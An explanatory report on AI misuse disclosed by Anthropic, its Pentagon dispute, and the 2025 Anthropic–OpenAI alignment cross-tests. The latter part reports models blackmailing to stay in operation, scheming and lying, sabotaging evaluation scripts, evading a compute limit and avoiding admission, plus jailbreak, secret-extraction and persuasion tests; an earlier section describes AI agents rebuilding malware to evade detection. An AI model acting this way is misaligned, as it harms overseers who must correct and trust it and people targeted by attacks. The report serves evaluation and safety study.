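In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had seen the same method used by every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out the work directly or coordinated it. Humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen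 data.

One of these attackers was a Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic's evidence linked to the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by publishing ways to recognise their tools, and automatic rebuilding makes that much less effective. Microsoft had described the same method of attack through hotel wifi in July 2026, which gives this case some outside support.

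Anthropic also disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. If these figures are right, the extortion of 17 organisations in a month was an early and fairly small example of this kind of attack.

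In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to assess what it calls uplift, or how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. It considers speed, scale and depth. This addresses one weakness of the 2025 report, though Anthropic still has to judge what would have happened without AI.

Hacking was one of seven areas the report covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, including state surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons software and biological research. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, though it may have missed others. The case was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. Anthropic said safeguards greatly reduced the two models' ability to do harmful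 hacking.

Anthropic now described disclosure as a responsibility. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as the Florida radio station WDBO noted. An Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation two days earlier, saying that AI companies were not acting responsibly.

### Eleven advisers

Anthropic (2025) announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on the same day as the 2025 threat report. The council was meant to help the company support the US government and its close allies in keeping a technological advantage. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* gives the backgrounds of its first 11 members.

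| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Former Republican senator for Missouri who sat on the intelligence committee |
| Jon Tester | Former Democratic senator for Montana who chaired the subcommittee on defence spending |
| David S. Cohen | Former deputy director of the CIA |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; former adviser to Senator John McCain |
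| Christopher Fonzone | Former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel; chief lawyer to the Director of National Intelligence under Biden |
| Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration in Trump's first term |
| Jill M. Hruby | Head of the same agency under Biden; former director of Sandia National Laboratories |
| Josh Hodges | Former national security adviser to the Republican House speaker Mike Johnson |
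| Mike Kuiken | Former national security adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer |
| Dave Luber | Former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency |
| Patrick M. Shanahan | Acting defence secretary in Trump's first term; former Boeing executive |

Anthropic gave the council three tasks: to help find and develop uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research; to deepen the company's partnerships with government; and to support industry standards for responsible national security work. The council is advisory, and none of these tasks involves approving or blocking a contract. Fontaine also belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that helps it achieve its public benefit mission.

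Anthropic already had government business. In July 2025 it had won a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon to develop prototype AI tools, as had Google, OpenAI and xAI. It had also launched Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security customers that "refuses less" when handling classified material. The company was offering Claude Gov to federal agencies for a symbolic $1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

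There is a reasonable case for such a council. A company whose models handle classified material needs people who know how agencies work, what the law allows and where a mistake would be dangerous. Luber's experience is relevant to the crimes in the threat report, and two former heads of the nuclear weapons agency could advise on risks that few software engineers understand. The mix of Republicans and Democrats might also have kept Anthropic from seeming partisan. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar body.

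Tom's Hardware saw the council mainly as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market, access to chips and influence over policy. The council's stated tasks partly support this reading, since finding new uses and deepening partnerships can both win business. Several members had ties to the defence industry. Shanahan, for example, ran the aircraft parts maker Spirit AeroSystems and sat on the board of the defence contractor Leidos. None of the published biographies mentions work on civil liberties or AI safety, so the council was better suited to advising Anthropic on how to serve the government than on when to refuse its requests.

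### The break with the Pentagon

Within six months Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of Claude. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

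On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump banned them across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic argued that the law Hegseth had cited in his letter allowed him to restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, not contractors' other dealings with the company.

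The political trouble came from the limits Anthropic put on its work with the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware had warned that the work itself could alienate some users and bring political baggage. Anthropic's refusal counts against the idea that it would always put government sales first, although its earlier loosening of terms supports that idea. Having eleven well-connected advisers did not prevent the break, and there is no public evidence of what they advised.

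Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed about the result. On 27 August 2026, a year to the day after Anthropic announced the council, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found it "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

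On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

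The administration has not been consistent either. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic was back in favour, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reported. A day later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the company was still a supply chain risk. That month the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

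On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

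## What did Anthropic and OpenAI find when they tested each other's models?

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested two general-purpose chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, usually with reasoning switched on.

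Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside a model because they would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models more than the products people were using. Neither company tried to estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic wanted to know the most concerning things a model might try if given the opportunity, according to passages of its report that VentureBeat quotes.

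### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic used three methods, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Automated auditors built on Claude, like those Anthropic used on Opus 4.1, held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. An investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Staff also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had a reason to do something harmful, such as leaking documents or denying someone medical care.

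Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. The detailed results support this for o3, which did better than Opus 4 on most measures. The results for o4-mini were weaker. VentureBeat reports that o4-mini, like the two chat models, often seemed a little more worrying than Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.

The main concern was misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or weapons, or plan attacks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* describes a conversation in which GPT-4.1 went from discussing security at sporting events to giving bomb-making instructions. A direct request was usually enough, and once a model started helping, it generally continued. The auditors used a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer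 gives a model) that encouraged GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to comply. Opus 4 resisted more but sometimes helped too.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user's delusions, often after resisting at first. This happened most with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. One user told GPT-4.1 that they had stopped taking psychiatric medication and could put out streetlights by walking under them, and the model said it was honoured to witness the discovery. But o3 also went along with a cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them, and advised the patient on how to document the evidence.

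Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) connected these findings to a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April. The parents alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts.

All the models occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders when they found large-scale crime in a simulated organisation and had broad permission to act. Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others. All of them also sometimes attempted blackmail when it could keep them in operation. In Anthropic's hand-built scenarios, o3 attempted it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had designed those scenarios with Claude's known tendencies in mind, which may partly explain the low rates.

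The caution that helped o3 on misuse also made it refuse inappropriately in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The Claude models were better at subtle sabotage, mainly because they were better at agentic work in general.

### Instructions and jailbreaks

OpenAI (2025) first tested what it calls the instruction hierarchy, the principle that a developer's system message should normally take priority over a user's requests. It put a secret in the system message and had simulated users try to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the easier of two tests. On the harder one, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini.

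Correct reasoning didn't always produce a correct answer. In one case, Opus 4 identified the attack and concluded that it should return an empty reply, but then explained this to the user and quoted the password in its explanation.

The Claude models also did best, slightly ahead of o3, when users spent several turns trying to talk them out of following a system message. But human testers had developed the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. The comparison probably favoured Claude, because prompts chosen for working on one model are likely to work less well on another.

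The scoring also had a problem. In one test, a system message required the model to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a life-threatening emergency. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain advice. The test counted this as a failure, though OpenAI agreed it was the right thing to do.

Claude's results were weaker on jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies prohibit and asked each in about 20 disguised forms. An automated grader rated how harmful each answer was, and the main score was the average harmlessness of the worst tenth, so even rare failures lowered it sharply. A model that gave harmless answers to 95% of the attempts and completely harmful answers to the other 5% would have a simple average of 0.95, but it would score 0.5 here because half of its worst tenth are failures.

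Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the grader, which judged blunt refusals more accurately than subtle ones. In one example, a prejudiced landlord wanted a professional way to turn tenants away. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone.

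Some of the Claude models' weakness was real, since they were more likely than o3 to answer a harmful request when someone rephrased it as a question about the past. They also resisted certain requests in less common languages only because they didn't understand them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly the easiest to jailbreak, even allowing for grader errors.

In another test, the model acted as a maths tutor who had to guide students without giving them the answer, and users tried to get the answer through ordinary persuasion. Far-fetched excuses failed against every model, but calm, plausible ones worked much better, and one of these succeeded against six of the seven models and settings that OpenAI tested.

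o3 and o4-mini did very well as tutors, and so did Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. The best two had different weaknesses: o3 gave way more readily to appeals to authority or kindness, and Sonnet 4 to claims that the rules had changed. Their relative scores therefore depended partly on which excuses OpenAI included.

### Refusing or guessing

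OpenAI also tested how often the models made things up when they could not search the web. One test asked for facts about real people, such as their birth dates and spouses, and counted an answer as a hallucination if any detail was wrong. The other, SimpleQA, used short factual questions with one correct answer. Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered far more, with more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

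An invented example shows the trade-off. Two models get the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 10 |
| Answered correctly | 15 | 45 |
| Answered wrongly | 15 | 45 |

Both are right half the time they answer. Model B gives three times as many correct answers and three times as many errors. Which is better depends on how much an error costs. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *p* points, the scores are:

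A = 15 − 15*p*

B = 45 − 45*p*

B scores higher than A if the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a correct answer (*p* < 1), and A scores higher if the penalty is larger. At *p* = 2, for example, A scores −15 and B scores −45, but a model that refused every question would score 0, higher than both. Refusing is most useful when a model refuses the questions it would have got wrong.

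It isn't clear how well the Claude models chose which questions to refuse. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the models were aware of their uncertainty, but on SimpleQA the ratio of correct to wrong answers was roughly the same for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3. If the Claude models had been good at refusing questions they would get wrong, their remaining answers should have been more accurate than o3's, unless they had less knowledge to begin with. The published results don't show whether they chose poorly or had less knowledge.

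Music and entertainment questions were the hardest. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of them and was right on a quarter of those it answered, or about 5 correct answers and 14 errors per hundred questions. Opus 4 refused 62% and was right on half of the rest, or about 19 correct answers and 19 errors. SimpleQA became almost trivial for current models with web search, so these results mainly concern models working from memory.

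### Scheming

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, on a set of tests for scheming. OpenAI used the term broadly, to include lying, deliberately underperforming and reward hacking. The tests checked whether models took a misaligned action and whether they lied about it afterwards.

The tests used 13 simulated environments. In one, an agent could get access to a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then faced a situation in which using it would give a much better result. Another tested whether an agent rewriting an evaluation script would plant bugs to lower the success rate, knowing that its funding depended on a low rate.

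OpenAI ran each of the 13 environments 100 times, recorded how often the model schemed, and averaged the rates. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages. Opus 4 schemed more often with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini's average was about as high as Opus 4's with reasoning. Overall, the two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate.

This average doesn't show how a model's scheming was spread across the 13 environments. A model that schemed in every run in one environment and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, about the same as a model that schemed in 8% of runs in every environment. OpenAI therefore also counted the environments in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% or below 50%.

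In its written reasoning, o3 usually said explicitly when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception, even while deceiving someone. In one environment, Opus 4 got around a limit on computing power and, when confronted, planned an explanation that would avoid a direct admission. Developers monitor a model's reasoning partly to catch deception, so two models with the same scheming rate may not be equally easy to supervise.

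Some of the reasoning also mentioned that the situation might be a test. OpenAI said in a later post that such awareness had already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

### Why the results do not rank the companies

The companies originally designed many of the tests to find faults in their own models. OpenAI developed nearly all the scheming environments against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude. Such tests are likely to be hardest on the models they were made for, so each company may have made the other's models look somewhat better than they were.

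Anthropic's setup may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage, because its tools mostly communicated with the models in a text format that went against OpenAI's recommended practice. Some tests involved writing the start of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do. Anthropic also left out the more powerful o3-pro because it did not work with the API its tools supported best. It relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have introduced bias.

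OpenAI's models accept a developer message in addition to a system message. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison to be fair. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutoring test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75, so the main scores may understate how well OpenAI's models could stick to a developer's instructions in real products.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with simulated users and found them too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found in its jailbreak tests that the same two models were easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models. This is probably the most reliable finding, because the two companies reached it by different methods.

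OpenAI's more general conclusion, that reasoning models tended to do best, is less reliable. Its own results included several exceptions: Sonnet 4 as a tutor, Opus 4 on scheming, and GPT-4o, which did best on the questions about people. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to emphasise reasoning, because it had just launched GPT-5 and was promoting the model's reasoning as one of its advantages.

### The dispute over access to Claude

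On 1 August, after the testing had finished but before the results came out, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, which prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice.

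According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and the handling of subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Some of the disputed work was therefore similar to safety testing.

Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but didn't make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. Techzine reported that both companies considered the dispute unrelated to the joint tests. Even so, the dispute showed that such an arrangement is fragile, because each company needs permission from a competitor that can withdraw it for commercial reasons.

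### From one exchange to embedded assessors

The two companies don't appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second exchange between August 2025 and July 2026. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Anyone with access to a model can use a tool like this to audit it without a formal agreement between developers. A second version, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic.

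Anthropic continued to test competitors' models on its own initiative. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

Outside organisations also took on more of the testing. OpenAI writes in an account of its external testing that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Opus 4.1 and two later Claude models for sabotage of research and found none. It had made its simulations more realistic, but the models could still recognise some of the safety scenarios.

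In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The 2025 exchange had covered only models that were already public.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before then, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does external testing itself, but the 2025 exercise was limited in this way, since neither company could see how the other trained its models or supervised them internally.

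That month several leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

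The Transluce project is closer to the 2025 exchange. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI to assess how well the company's internal alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to do this. He thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge but hoped it would be a step towards fulfilling it.
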